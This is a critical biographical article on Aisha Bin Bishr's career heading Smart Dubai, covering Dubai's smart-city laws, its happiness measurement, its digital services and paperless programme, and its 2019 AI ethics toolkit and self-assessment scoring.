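# Aisha Bin Bishr: the career of Smart Dubai's founding Director General

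## Education and government career up to her appointment in 2015

Aisha Bint Butti Bin Bishr is an Emirati official who headed Smart Dubai, the government body in charge of Dubai's digital transformation, from its creation in November 2015 until 2020. She was its first Director General, the title Dubai gives to the head of a government department. In those years Smart Dubai ran programmes to share government data, end paper use in public offices and bring blockchain into public services, and in 2019 it issued ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence. Before her appointment she worked in public administration, most recently in the office that carries out the initiatives of Dubai's Ruler.

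Later biographies make a larger claim. O'Reilly's *Aisha Bin Bishr*, the opening of a book chapter about her, calls her the "first woman to lead the transformation of a smart city globally". A smart city uses connected digital systems and shared data to run its services. No agreed list exists of such cities or of the people who have run them, so the claim is nearly impossible to check. The decree that appointed her supports the narrower claim that she was the first person to hold a new post.

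### How Dubai's government works

Dubai is one of the seven emirates of the United Arab Emirates and has its own government alongside the federal one. Bin Bishr made her career in both governments. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, who is Ruler of Dubai and also Vice President and Prime Minister of the UAE, led both.

The Ruler legislates in his own name. In the Supreme Legislation Committee's English version of *Law No. (26) of 2015 Regulating Data Dissemination and Exchange*, the preamble ends with "Do hereby issue this Law". The Ruler uses laws to create public bodies and set their powers, and decrees for narrower acts such as naming a board or a Director General.

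Under him, the Executive Council runs the departments and acts through resolutions. Its chairman in 2015 was the Crown Prince, Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed. In July 2015, according to the Government of Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed approves organizational structure of Dubai Smart Gov*, he issued a resolution that set the internal structure of a single agency, including its two main divisions and its internal auditors. The Executive Office, where Bin Bishr worked before 2015, is separate from the Executive Council. The World Economic Forum's *Aisha Miran*, a profile of another Dubai official who began her career at the Executive Office, describes it as a private office of Sheikh Mohammed.

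Dubai had been moving its services online for about fifteen years before Bin Bishr took over Smart Dubai. Gugler, Alburai and Stalder (2021), in *Smart City Strategy of Dubai*, trace online government there to an information technology strategy of 1999 and an e-government initiative of 2000, with a department of its own from 2009. Bin Bishr told Emirates Woman that she was the first woman appointed "to develop a smart city from the ground up". That description fits the organisation she headed, which started from nothing, better than it fits the city.

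### Education

Bin Bishr earned a bachelor's degree in applied science, specialising in business information technology, at the Higher Colleges of Technology, a public college system in the UAE. She then earned an MPhil in policy and research on engineering, science and technology, and a PhD in management, science, technology and innovation, both at Manchester Business School in England. Judging by their titles, these two degrees dealt more with how governments and organisations direct technology than with how engineers build it.

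The earliest profile to list these degrees is *Aisha Bin Bishr*, from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications. It describes her as still at the Executive Office, so she held the doctorate before her appointment in November 2015. It also lists a qualification in public finance management from the Dubai School of Government, an executive programme at the Swiss business school IMD, and a two-year course for young leaders at a centre named after Sheikh Mohammed. *H.E. Dr. Aisha Bin Bishr*, a profile by the business school INSEAD from her time as Director General, adds a course in "mindful leadership" under the Prime Minister's Office.

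The Wilson Center's *Dr. Aisha Bint Butti Bin Bishr* lists the same degrees, but it shares whole sentences with the INSEAD and ITU profiles. All three probably go back to one text that she or her staff supplied, so they should count as one source. None of them gives a year for any degree or the title of a thesis. The UN Statistics Division's biography of her lists an "Outstanding Alumni Award 2017" from the University of Manchester's Middle East centre. This slightly supports the claim that she studied there, since universities normally give alumni awards only to former students, but it is also an entry in a speaker's biography and not a university record.

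### From the Ministry of Labour to the Executive Office

Bin Bishr's interest in government went back to childhood, according to *What We Can Learn From Dubai About Overcoming Gender Discrimination* (Blankson, 2017), a profile first written for Forbes. Blankson writes that as a girl she wanted to know what went on in the men's majlis, a gathering closed to women where men received visitors and discussed public business.

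The available figures date the start of Bin Bishr's career only roughly, to the early or middle 1990s. ITU credits her with 20 years in public-sector information and communication technology, which would mean she started around 1995. That figure may be out of date, because the profile is evidently an older text that was only partly updated. It calls a 2012 award her latest, although INSEAD lists a Community Service Medal that the interior minister gave her in 2013. O'Reilly, writing after December 2020, gives the figure as 27 years. Bin Bishr told Emirates Woman only that her career "began in the UAE government", in "various roles". The biographies emphasise technology throughout, but they name no employer, system or project from this period.

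Her first post with a recorded title was Assistant Undersecretary for support services at the federal Ministry of Labour. In a UAE ministry, the undersecretary is the senior official below the minister, and each assistant undersecretary runs part of the ministry. She was responsible for the ministry's own management, not labour policy. INSEAD says she developed and carried out policies on strategic management, partnerships and "change management", which means handling reorganisations and new ways of working. No biography gives dates for the post, but it came before the Executive Office, so she had left it by March 2014 at the latest.

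Her ministry job was relevant to her later work because Smart Dubai would depend on getting other departments to change their procedures, which is at least as much an administrative problem as a technical one. The biographies list her duties and prizes, including a 2012 award for "Corporate Management Excellence" from a body that honours women leaders in the Middle East, but they report no results, so it is unclear how well she did at the ministry.

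She moved from the ministry to Dubai's own government as Assistant Director General of the Executive Office. INSEAD described the office's job as implementing the Ruler's vision of making Dubai "#1 globally" and being a source of "futuristic initiatives". In other words, the Ruler's new projects began there before they had their own departments. Telecom Review lists her in the post in 2014, when she opened its industry summit with a speech about Smart Dubai.

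### The Smart Dubai initiative and its task force

Sheikh Mohammed announced the plan to make Dubai a smart city in October 2013. The Dubai newspaper Al Bayan summarised the aim as managing all the city's facilities and services through connected electronic systems. Sheikh Mohammed set up a Higher Committee to carry out the plan. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the head of the Executive Office, chaired the committee, and the Crown Prince supervised it.

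Gulf News' *Higher committee formed to implement Dubai Smart City project* lists the nine other members. They included the heads of economic development, tourism, the police and Dubai eGovernment, as well as the chairman of du and the chief executive of Etisalat, both telecommunications companies. Sheikh Hamdan said business was included because people in Dubai get many of their services from airlines, shopping malls, hotels and banks rather than from government departments. Bin Bishr was not on the committee, but came to the project through the Executive Office, which the committee's chairman ran.

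The strategy followed on 5 March 2014. Dubai Protocol's *Mohamed Bin Rashid Launches Strategy to Transform Dubai Into a Smart City* (2014) describes six themes and 100 initiatives, in areas including transport, infrastructure, electricity, economic services and urban planning. The government also undertook to make 1,000 of its services "smart" within three years. A week later the Crown Prince told the committee that the existing arrangement needed to change. "All the services shall be presented via one portal," he said, according to Dubai Protocol's *Hamdan bin Mohammed attends the Supreme Committee for Dubai's transition* (2014), and the government's applications should look like the work of one emirate. So from the start, the separate digital services built by each department were a bigger difficulty than a lack of services. The Crown Prince also promised to name the smartest department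 at the end of the year.

According to an ITU case study of Dubai, the initiative also aimed to make the city the world's smartest by 2017, with happiness as a decisive measure of success. In a 2016 interview, ArabNet's *Smart Dubai*, Bin Bishr described the aim as making Dubai "the happiest city by 2017". The ITU study also lists four more practical aims: to use resources efficiently, to fit services smoothly into daily life, to protect people and information, and to offer residents and businesses the best possible experience. An outsider could check a count of 1,000 services, but whether a city is the "smartest" or "happiest" depends almost entirely on who chooses the measure.

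Bin Bishr led the Smart Dubai task force from the announcement in March 2014 until the formation of the Smart Dubai Office. The task force belonged to the Executive Office, which according to the ITU study launched the initiative and managed the emirate's smart city projects throughout those twenty months. The task force seems to have been the project's working staff, under the committee of department heads and executives. Her profiles describe how she represented the initiative to outside organizations. She spoke for it at the City Protocol Society and at the GSMA, the trade association of mobile phone operators, and accepted a token of appreciation from the Swedish embassy and trade council and the telecoms company Ericsson. The profiles do not give the task force's size, budget or other members, and her part in particular decisions of 2014 and 2015 is difficult to establish. She was, however,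 already running the team whose work the new Office would take over when the government came to choose its head.

### The laws and decrees of November 2015

The Ruler gave the project its permanent form with two laws and two decrees, all in force from 26 November 2015. The state news agency, WAM, summarised them in a report that ran in Khaleej Times and, under the title *Work as a team to build UAE's future*, in Gulf News.

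Law No. 29 abolished the Higher Committee of 2013 and an Executive Committee added in 2014, and replaced them with a standing body, the Smart Dubai Office, which the reports call the Dubai Smart City Office. The Office could set the emirate's overall policy and strategic plans for information technology and digital government. It supervised the "smart transformation" of departments and approved their shared projects. It could also sign partnerships inside and outside Dubai, keep a central database of smart city projects, build a common portal, and set performance indicators to check whether departments followed its policies. This remained its legal basis until 2020, when a new law renamed the Office the Smart Dubai Department, as Emirates 24/7 reported in *Mohammed bin Rashid issues Law on Smart Dubai*.

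The budget provisions mattered most to departments used to buying their own computers. The Office could approve relevant plans and budgets, but had to do so "in coordination with" the Department of Finance and other departments. Khaleej Times does not explain who prevailed if they disagreed. The law also required every government entity to cooperate with the Office, but the published summary mentions no penalty for entities that were slow to do so.

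The data law that Sheikh Mohammed issued in the same year granted firmer powers. According to Al Bayan, the chairman of the Executive Council sets penalties for violations, and selected staff of the Dubai Data Establishment, created in 2016, can formally record offences and call on the police for help. No such powers appear in the accounts of Law No. 29. Bin Bishr's Office could plan, approve and measure, but otherwise depended on persuasion and on the known wishes of the Ruler and the Crown Prince. Those wishes mattered a good deal because the two men make the laws and issue the resolutions.

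Law No. 30 set up the Dubai Smart City Establishment to run the systems that departments share, including finance, procurement, human resources, email and archiving. The Establishment replaced Dubai Smart Government, an existing agency whose structure the Executive Council had approved only that July. It also reviewed departments' technology plans and budgets. Its general strategy for digital government needed the Office's approval, and Gugler and colleagues describe the Establishment as the technological arm of Smart Dubai, under the Office's supervision. This gave the Office more than a policy role, because overseeing the shared systems that departments use for work such as payroll and email gave it leverage over them.

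Decree No. 37 named a nine-member board for the Office, with a renewable three-year term. Saeed Mohammed Al Tayer became chairman. The vice-chairman, Ahmed bin Humaidan, had been Director General of Dubai eGovernment when he joined the Higher Committee in 2013, so he brought some experience from the older online programme. Bin Bishr was an ordinary member, and Decree No. 38 then appointed her Director General. Another ordinary member was Hamad Obaid Al Mansouri, whom the Ruler later chose to head the Dubai Digital Authority, as the Government of Dubai Media Office announced in *Mohammed bin Rashid issues law establishing Dubai Digital Authority*.

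She therefore ran the Office and sat on its board, but another official chaired the board. According to Al Bayan, Al Tayer, rather than Bin Bishr, issued the 2017 resolution adopting the emirate's detailed policies on how departments must classify, publish, exchange and protect their data.

The Executive Council also kept considerable control through its chairman, Crown Prince Sheikh Hamdan. He, or someone he authorised, issued the resolutions that put Law No. 29 into effect, and he had the power to appoint the Establishment's Director General. He also appointed two of Bin Bishr's senior colleagues as she began her term, making Younis Al Ali Deputy Director General and Wesam Lootah chief executive from 1 December 2015. Khaleej Times is inconsistent about where Al Ali was to work, placing him at the Establishment in one paragraph and at the Office in another.

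## Running Smart Dubai, 2015 to 2020

While still at the Executive Office, Bin Bishr had argued for the Ruler's goal of making Dubai the "happiest city on Earth". In The National's *Touchscreen kiosks across Dubai will measure happiness*, she said smart cities are about sensors and data, "but why do we do all of this? To make people happier."

In later interviews, she explained how she connected technology to happiness. "Bureaucratic inefficiency can exact a steep emotional cost," she told Williams in *Building Happiness in Dubai*, an interview for the advisory firm Brunswick. She argued that a city gives people a better life when it shortens queues and cleans its air, and that an app that improves nobody's experience "is not worth it". She also saw a commercial benefit, saying that "being smart pays off" because efficient cities keep companies and workers who might otherwise leave.

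### The Happiness Agenda

Smart Dubai turned the goal into a programme in May 2016 and called it the Happiness Agenda. Bin Bishr told OpenGov Asia that the work involved finding out what people in Dubai need, educating officials and residents, changing services, and measuring the results. She also listed five needs, which her office took from psychology: pleasant experiences, easy access to services, satisfaction with life, a sense of purpose, and the personal and outside conditions that make the other four possible. A digital government agency can make services easy to access, but it is much less clear how it would give people a sense of purpose.

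More than two dozen departments nominated "Happiness Champions" to promote the agenda among their colleagues. A happiness campaigner who visited Dubai at the UAE's expense wrote an admiring article for The Solutions Journal, in which she counted 84 projects in 16 programmes. She also described a tool that scored proposed projects on their likely effects on well-being and suggested how to redesign the weak ones.

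Bin Bishr was inconsistent about defining happiness. "We don't want to define happiness," she said in GeoConnexion's *We want you to be happy* (2017), because it differs from person to person. Yet she told OpenGov Asia that everyone in the city would contribute to a "unified definition". She may have meant a shared list of needs rather than a shared feeling. But her office had also set a target of 95% happiness by 2021, so it needed something to count, and in practice it counted taps on a screen.

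### What the Happiness Meter measures

Bin Bishr's team built a prototype of the Happiness Meter in October 2014, a year before the Smart Dubai Office existed. The meter shows customers three faces (happy, neutral and unhappy) on a website, in an app or on a tablet at a service counter. *Smart Dubai Happiness Meter* (Geray, 2019) lists what the system stores with each tap: the rating, the department, the service, the channel, the time and, for some channels, the location. Customers can also leave a comment or rate particular things such as speed, staff and privacy. Geray worked for the Smart Dubai Office, so this is an inside account, although a UN-backed initiative published it.

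The results appear at once on a dashboard, where department heads see their own department's votes and the city's leaders see all of them. If one counter gets many unhappy votes, the manager can identify it and look for the cause. The Meter seems well suited to this job, because spotting a sudden change does not require a representative sample of the population.

By the end of 2018 people had cast more than 22.5 million votes at over 4,400 places and digital services, and the city-wide score stood at 90%. That score measures customer service. People vote only if they use a service and choose to respond, and one person can vote many times. Someone who gave up on a confusing website may never see the three faces. Geray's list contains nothing about the voter's income, occupation or nationality, so the score cannot show whether a construction worker and a bank manager have the same experience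 of the city. Alistair Maclenan, who interviewed Bin Bishr for GeoConnexion, wondered whether people would press the happy face "out of habit or fear", which the Meter cannot detect.

Emirates 24/7 reported that customer votes made up 70% of a department's final score for 2017, and use of digital channels made up the other 30%. This gave departments an incentive to move customers online, even if they were no happier there.

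The score moved little during her term. Bin Bishr told Khaleej Times that it had reached 90% in 2016, and Geray gives the same figure for 2018. Smart Dubai's web page *Happiness Meter* gives 96% for 2023, after she had left.

Her office also measured happiness with a better instrument, a survey of more than 2,000 residents and then another of 10,000, with the second sample chosen to match the city's population. The surveys included the Cantril ladder, on which people rate their lives from zero, the worst possible life, to ten, the best. They showed that housing was closely linked to happiness among Emiratis, and Smart Dubai began working with the public housing agency on its services. This finding was more useful than a score of 90%, because housing was something the government could change.

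*Cities and Happiness* (De Neve and Krekel, 2020) used the same ladder to rank 186 cities by their residents' average answers in Gallup polls from 2014 to 2018. Helsinki came first. Dubai was 39th, four places behind Abu Dhabi, according to Emirates Woman. That put Dubai in the top quarter of the list, but far from the happiest city on Earth.

### The Smart Dubai 2021 strategy

The Smart Dubai 2021 strategy was the wider plan for 2017 to 2021. The UAE Government lists its four pillars as seamless, efficient, safe and personalised. These restated the practical aims of the 2014 initiative. The government planned to judge the results by customer happiness, economic growth, and the resilience of resources and infrastructure. It also set six objectives, for the city's liveability, economy, society, transport, environment and government.

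Bin Bishr set out the targets in a column for Khaleej Times. Her office would track progress with 42 strategic indicators and 58 additional ones. By 2021, driverless systems were to carry 12% of trips in the city, digital services were to meet 90% of residents' daily needs, and the government was to stop using paper and cash. Many of these targets lay outside her control. For example, her office could only press the transport authority to move faster. Smart Dubai had most influence over the digital services that departments shared.

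### DubaiNow, UAE PASS and Dubai Pulse

DubaiNow, an app that dates from 2015, puts the services of many departments in one place. Bin Bishr said in GovInsider's *How AI is powering Dubai's pursuit of happiness* that residents had told Smart Dubai they were "frustrated" at having to visit a different website for each transaction. The app let them pay utility bills and police fines, renew trade licences and book hospital appointments without knowing which department provided each service.

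By November 2020 it offered more than 120 services from over 30 public and private organisations, according to Dubai Media Office's *Smart Dubai Celebrates 5 Years of Accomplishments and Successes*. It had handled 11.47 million transactions worth AED 6.03 billion, an average of about AED 526 each, which suggests that people used it largely to pay bills, fines and fees.

Smart Dubai claimed in *Dubai Government cuts annual paper consumption by 74 million pieces* (2019) that digital services had cut the trips a person needed to make to service centres from 23 a year to 9, saving 28 hours. For a population of three million, that would be about 42 million fewer trips every year. DubaiNow handled barely a quarter as many transactions in five years. Either other websites and apps accounted for most of the reduction, or the 14 trips are an estimate of what a typical user could avoid.

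Any such app needs a way to identify its users. UAE PASS provides this by giving each citizen or resident one digital identity, tied to the physical identity card, for logging in to services and signing documents. By November 2020 it gave access to more than 5,000 services from over 100 organisations across the country. Smart Dubai built it with the federal telecommunications regulator and the Abu Dhabi Digital Authority, and without them it could hardly have become a national identity.

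Dubai Pulse is the platform through which departments publish and exchange data under the 2015 data law. In November 2020 it held 637 datasets, of which 246 were open to the public and 391 were shared, meaning that only authorised users could see them. In Oxford Business Group's *Aisha bin Bishr, Director-General, Smart Dubai Office*, a 2018 interview, Bin Bishr said she wanted to "open" 400 datasets within two years, and explained that this meant collecting and classifying them. The platform easily passed her target by that definition, but fell well short if "open" has its usual meaning of data that anyone may use.

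She also said that many departments had not known how useful their data was until the law made them look at it. This may have been the more important change, though it is hard to measure. Gugler and colleagues cite a saving of $97.5 million a year from the platform, but the figure comes from Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which sells such technology.

### The blockchain strategy

A blockchain is a record of transactions that several parties hold in matching copies, so that no single party can quietly alter it. Bin Bishr gave the example of payments, telling Oxford Business Group that government bodies and their clients could need almost 45 days to reconcile their accounts. If they all worked from one shared record, they would have little left to reconcile. She had 13 test cases at the time and planned to move "100% of applicable services" to blockchain by 2020.

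The results are difficult to judge. Geray counted more than 20 planned uses in 2019. Wesam Lootah, the chief executive of Smart Dubai's technology arm, said that a payment system linked to blockchain had collected AED 67 billion in almost 50 million transactions since 2015, according to IMD's *Can digital technology turn Dubai into the world's smartest, happiest city?* (2019). But he did not say how much of that money blockchain had helped to process. The official review of November 2020 lists a city-wide blockchain policy, three annual competitions for start-ups and a series of conferences, but not the number of services running on blockchain. Without that number, it is unclear whether she met her target, and even with it, people could have disagreed about what "applicable" meant.

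### The paperless strategy

Sheikh Hamdan launched the Dubai Paperless Strategy in February 2018. After 2021, no government employee or customer was to need a printed document. Smart Dubai divided the work into three parts: building the technology, changing laws that required paper, and persuading people to give up printing. Departments joined in five groups. The first group had six departments, including the police and the electricity and water authority, which together had used 64 million sheets in 2017. By the end of 2018 they had cut this by 57%, against a target of 50%, as Smart Dubai's *Dubai Paperless Strategy completes phase one* (2019) reported.

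Offices could check a customer's identity through UAE PASS instead of asking for a photocopied passport, and departments could process forms through the government's shared administrative systems instead of passing them from desk to desk. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Paperless Strategy* reported that by about April 2020, fourteen departments had changed more than 250 services and 500 internal procedures. They had eliminated 169.3 million of the 261 million sheets of paper they normally used in a year.

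The table sets the forecast beside the results that the government later announced.

| | Forecast | Reported in 2020 | Reported in late 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | over 1 billion sheets a year | 169.3 million sheets a year | over 336 million sheets |
| Money | AED 900 million | AED 725 million | over AED 1.3 billion |
| Time | 125 million hours | 7.7 million hours | over 14 million hours |
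| Trees | 130,000 | about 20,350 | over 39,000 |

Lootah gave the forecast in November 2019 without stating a period, but it was almost certainly annual. Dubai Media Office's *Smart Dubai Department Launches '100% Paperless Stamp'* describes a cut of a billion sheets "each year", which would "in turn" save the trees and the money. In a 2021 McKinsey interview, *A city in the palm of your hand*, Lootah expected savings of more than $250 million a year, roughly AED 900 million. Bin Bishr, however, told Williams that the strategy would save "over $10 million" a year, about one twenty-fifth of the official forecast. Either one of the figures is badly wrong or they measure different costs.

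The AED 725 million in savings reported in 2020 covered about two years and the forecast covered only one, so savings had not reached four-fifths of the forecast, as the two figures might suggest. The November 2020 review repeated the savings figure announced that spring, so it did not show how much the departments had saved since then.

Smart Dubai expected each person to save 40 hours a year, or about 125 million hours for a little over three million people. That forecast seems to have counted the public's time, while the 7.7 million hours reported in 2020 were hours of government labour. The two figures are not comparable, which is the main reason the shortfall looks enormous.

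The four rows amount to one or two self-reported measurements. In both sets of results, the money saved comes to about AED 93 or 94 for every hour saved, so most of it is probably the value of staff time. The tree figure follows from the paper figure, at roughly one tree for every 8,000 sheets. The departments counted their own paper and reported the totals to Smart Dubai. Even so, the strategy very likely cut paper use a great deal.

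The government declared the work complete in December 2021, after Bin Bishr had left. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai has become the world's first paperless government* gives the final figures for paper, money and time across all 45 departments. The tree count comes from *Dubai Completes 98% of Its Paperless Strategy's Objectives* (2021), which the same office published two months earlier.

These figures contradict the claim in later biographies that Bin Bishr eliminated a billion sheets of paper a year. Lootah told McKinsey that people dealing with the government had used 325 million sheets annually before the strategy began. The final saving of 336 million included internal paperwork too, and was probably a running total rather than a yearly rate. The billion was a forecast that she repeated in interviews, and the biographies reported it as a result. The last figure from her time in office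 was a reduction of about 169 million sheets a year across fourteen departments.

### Who did the work

Bin Bishr led the whole organisation, but other people ran much of what it produced. Lootah's technology arm operated the shared systems, and he explained in interviews how DubaiNow and UAE PASS worked. Younus Al Nasser, an Assistant Director General, headed the Dubai Data Establishment, which was responsible for carrying out the data law. Both men spoke for Smart Dubai in the anniversary review of November 2020, which does not mention Bin Bishr.

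According to that review, the Government Resources Planning Systems, the shared administrative systems of more than 65 public bodies, saved AED 4.3 billion between 2003 and 2015, one of the largest savings it lists. This saving is not part of Bin Bishr's record, because her Office was created in the last five weeks of that period. The Office inherited the systems and kept them running.

She did not usually claim sole credit. She said that Smart Dubai "could not have accomplished" the first paperless results without the departments. When Khaleej Times asked her to explain Smart Dubai's success, she named the leadership's vision and the work of bringing public and private bodies together. That is probably a fair description of her own job. She set strategies, recruited departments to them and spoke publicly for the whole effort. The number of departments that joined the paperless strategy suggests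 she did this well, although the Crown Prince's backing must have made it hard for any of them to refuse.

### International roles

Her work abroad began with a set of smart city indicators from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, meant to let a city track how efficient and sustainable its operations were. ITU later confirmed that Dubai became the first city to test them in 2015, while she still led the task force. Singapore and others followed. Smart Dubai's *First city to successfully implement KPIs for smart sustainable cities* (2019) reports that Dubai received a certificate in October 2019 as the first city to implement the version backed by several UN agencies. The certificate does not show that Dubai scored best on the indicators.

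She also headed the cities group of the World Happiness Council, which Sheikh Mohammed launched in March 2017 under the economist Jeffrey Sachs. The council, also called the Global Council for Happiness and Wellbeing in *How To Open Doors To Happiness* (2019), collected policies that governments had tried and assessed the evidence for them. Bin Bishr presented its chapter on cities in February 2018. Al Bawaba's *Smart Dubai Presents 'Happy Cities' Chapter in 'Global Happiness Policy Report'* (2018), a press release, lists two projects she ran, Dubai Pulse and DubaiNow, among the success stories her group selected, alongside projects in Boston, Quito and Seoul.

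Her role in the World Economic Forum is less well documented. She presented a paper there on the 2021 strategy, and Khaleej Times based her column on it, but this does not show that she held a position at the Forum.

### Criticism and her replies

Much of the research on Smart Dubai comes from people close to it. Geray worked there, as did Al-Azzawi, whose book chapter *Dubai Happiness Agenda* (2019) covers how the office pursued its goal. Dubai's own school of government published *A smart city for public value* (2016), a study of the project's first phase.

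The most direct outside criticism comes from Breslow's article *The smart city and the containment of informality* (Urban Studies, 2021), which argues that Smart Dubai served three purposes: projecting the image of a smart city to compete for well-paid residents, strengthening Dubai's position as a hub for international business, and helping the authorities contain informality, meaning life and work outside official planning and control. Bin Bishr would probably not have denied the first two. She told Oxford Business Group that one goal was to attract investors, and told Williams that efficient services make a city more attractive to business. She and Breslow differ over control, which she does not mention as a motive in her interviews.

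Other critics object to the political conditions in which the government talks about happiness. *UAE*, an opinion piece in Middle East Eye, contrasts the country's happiness policies with a cybercrime law that lets the authorities detain online critics and a camera network in Abu Dhabi that reportedly tracks people from their front doors. Smart Dubai was not responsible for either, but both are relevant to its data because people may answer a government's questions less freely if criticism can get them arrested.

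Smart Dubai's plans also went beyond asking people to tap one of three faces on a screen. It collected keywords from social media to find out where people were anxious, and signed an agreement with a Japanese company, Smartmedical, to study technology that detects emotions in a person's voice. The agreement does not show that the office ever used the technology on the public. Unlike people who choose to tap a face, those whose voices or posts the government analyses may not know about it.

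Williams asked Bin Bishr how she answered critics who thought the risks to privacy outweighed the benefits. She replied that governments must regulate such technologies, and pointed to the AI ethics guidelines that Smart Dubai had issued. She said technology that is not transparent and fair will "lose support and face obstruction". She added that cities are best placed to enforce good conduct because they are close to local values and often have enough legal power. Her argument gives governments a practical reason to behave well, since they would lose public support if they misused the technology. That reason is weaker in Dubai, where the Ruler makes the laws, than in places where residents can object openly or vote a government out.

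## AI projects and the 2019 ethics guidelines

The ethics guidelines that Bin Bishr cited when responding to her critics came out in January 2019. By then Smart Dubai had been offering the public an AI service for more than two years.

### Rashid and the AI Lab

That service was Saad, later renamed Rashid, an assistant that answered questions from entrepreneurs and investors about business licences. Smart Dubai's technology arm launched it in October 2016 with IBM and the Department of Economic Development, according to TradeArabia's *Smart Dubai outlines artificial intelligence roadmap* (2017). It ran on Watson, IBM's software for interpreting questions in ordinary language.

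Lootah told the Veolia Institute (2018) that Rashid, the virtual assistant, drew current information from departments' internal systems. When users asked about a subject it did not cover, government specialists taught it the answers. Bin Bishr told GovInsider that Rashid would become a "personal concierge" that could book flights and cabs or find a school, and that DubaiNow would use AI to suggest services based on each user's past transactions.

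The AI Lab followed in March 2017, also in partnership with IBM. TahawulTech's *Smart Dubai teams up with IBM for AI Lab launch* lists the lab's three tasks: training officials, company staff and students; helping organisations build prototypes; and helping them bring new AI services to market. IBM gave departments expertise and trial versions free of charge, which also introduced them to its products.

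"We have no choice but to embrace technology," Bin Bishr said at the launch, according to Khaleej Times. She wanted AI to replace call centres and help parents choose schools. The Lab later worked on a school finder with Dubai's education regulator, the Knowledge and Human Development Authority.

Five government bodies joined the Lab's first training workshop in July 2017 and seven joined the second, according to Al Bawaba's *Smart Dubai Organises Training Workshop to Help Implement Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. Bin Bishr said that by 2018 more than 250 government employees had been trained in AI programming languages. That is a respectable number for a new programme, but it doesn't measure how many of them went on to build anything.

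### What the Ethical AI Toolkit contains

Smart Dubai published the Ethical AI Toolkit on 8 January 2019. It contained broad principles, more detailed guidelines, and a self-assessment tool that developers and operators could use to rate their own systems. Smart Dubai's *Artificial Intelligence Principles & Ethics* names the intended users as government bodies, private companies and anyone interested in how AI affects city services.

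The principles fall into four groups, which Song (2023) sets out in full in *Case study of the U4SSC Guiding principles for artificial intelligence in cities*.

| Group | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Ethics | AI systems that are fair, accountable, transparent and as explainable as technically possible |
| Security | Systems that are safe, secure and under human control, and that cannot hurt, destroy or deceive people on their own |
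| Humanity | Systems with human values that benefit society, and a plan for a future of increasingly intelligent AI |
| Inclusiveness | Global governance, shared benefits, and respect for freedom, dignity and privacy |

The humanity group is the most forward-looking. The UAE National Program for Artificial Intelligence's *AI Guide*, a federal handbook, summarises it as requiring AI to be beneficial and aligned with human values "in both the long and short term". Aligned here means acting in keeping with what people value, even as a system becomes more capable. This was a distant concern for Dubai's own projects in 2019, which were mostly assistants and risk scores.

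The detailed guidelines expand only on the ethics group. Under the fairness guidelines, developers should check whether their data represents the people affected, test for bias before release, and consider whether different groups can use the system equally well. The UAE's federal government later reused the other three headings in *AI Ethics* (2022). In that document, accountability means that the people who design and run a system are responsible for its results, never the system itself. Transparency means telling people when AI has made a significant decision about them, and building systems whose failures someone can trace. Explainability means that a person affected by a decision can find out the main factors behind it.

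Smart Dubai compared its draft guidelines with other work in the field and consulted seven public bodies, including the transport, health and electricity authorities, the municipality and the telecommunications regulator. It also consulted Microsoft, IBM, Google, Etisalat and the accounting firm PwC, according to its launch announcement (Smart Dubai, 2019). The announcement lists no group representing residents or consumers. Most of those consulted built AI systems or planned to use them, so they could judge whether the guidelines were practical but were less likely to ask for strict ones.

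An AI Ethics Advisory Board first met on 19 March 2019 to advise on the toolkit's development. Younus Al Nasser, who ran the Dubai Data Establishment, chaired it. The members named by Smart Dubai (2019), who did not include Bin Bishr, came from the police, the electricity authority, the electronic security centre, Dubai's school of government, IBM, Microsoft, Google and a law firm. They also included an expert who worked with the OECD.

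### How the self-assessment tool works

A developer starts by describing the system and classifying its decisions as non-significant, significant or critical. The federal document uses the same categories and gives examples. Making an employee redundant is a significant decision, because it affects that person's finances. A criminal verdict that carries a life sentence is a critical one.

Smart Dubai's *AI System Ethics Self-Assessment Tool* first establishes which guidelines apply to a system. The developer then works through fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability, rating the system's performance on each guideline as full, partial or none. Guidelines phrased as "should" count for more than those phrased as "should consider". The tool also suggests remedies and includes questions about them.

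Under the scoring rules Smart Dubai published with the results page, a full rating earns 1 point, a partial rating 0.7 and none 0. The tool multiplies each guideline's points by its weight, adds the results, and divides the total by the highest possible score.

Suppose a bank wants AI to decide on loan applications. These decisions are significant because a refusal can change someone's circumstances. The rules do not state the exact weights, so this example counts a "should" as 2 and a "should consider" as 1. It also assumes that only six guidelines apply, far fewer than in a real assessment.

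| Guidelines | Bank's rating | Points earned | Points possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two "should" guidelines | Full | 4 | 4 |
| One "should" guideline | Partial | 1.4 | 2 |
| One "should" guideline, on letting applicants challenge a refusal | None | 0 | 2 |
| Two "should consider" guidelines | Full | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 7.4 | 10 |

The bank scores 74%. Smart Dubai calls anything above 70% "decent" and 50 to 70% moderate, and advises developers who score below 50% to make changes before going further. But the results page would also show the bank a red alert because it has done nothing about a highly recommended guideline, which it should address before it launches the system.

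The alerts are more useful than the percentage, because the scoring is lenient. A developer who rates every guideline as partly met scores exactly 70%, whatever the weights, and needs to meet only one of them fully to be rated "decent". Such a developer would probably see no alerts either. The score also depends entirely on the developer's own ratings, because the answers about remedies do not affect it. Smart Dubai warned that even a score of 100% does not make a system fully ethical.

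The tool also has no separate part for the security, humanity or inclusiveness principles. A developer could score well without showing that people can control the system or that it respects their privacy, the concern Bin Bishr's critics had raised.

### Bin Bishr's case for guidance before rules

When the toolkit was launched, Bin Bishr said that governments, companies and non-profit groups agreed AI needed regulation, but that the field was "not yet mature enough to devise fixed rules to govern it". She said organisations needed guidance in the meantime, and regulators had to start learning how to oversee the technology without "restrictions that could stifle innovation".

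Her view had hardly changed by February 2020, when Smart Dubai (2020) reported on the toolkit's first year. She now spoke of an "unofficial consensus" in favour of regulation but said that the field was not mature enough for "fixed rules or laws". She also argued that guidelines would prevent a "fragmented approach to ethics" in which each organisation followed its own standards. This statement and the earlier one both come from press releases and share much of their wording, so they are better evidence of her public position than of her reasoning.

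The case for waiting was reasonable in 2019, because a detailed law written for that year's chatbots would have aged badly. But her argument is weaker on how regulators would learn from the toolkit. They needed to see how organisations used it, and according to its instructions, nobody will audit or check the results. Smart Dubai collected data on use and invited feedback, which is a start, but regulators learn little from a developer's unchecked opinion of its own system.

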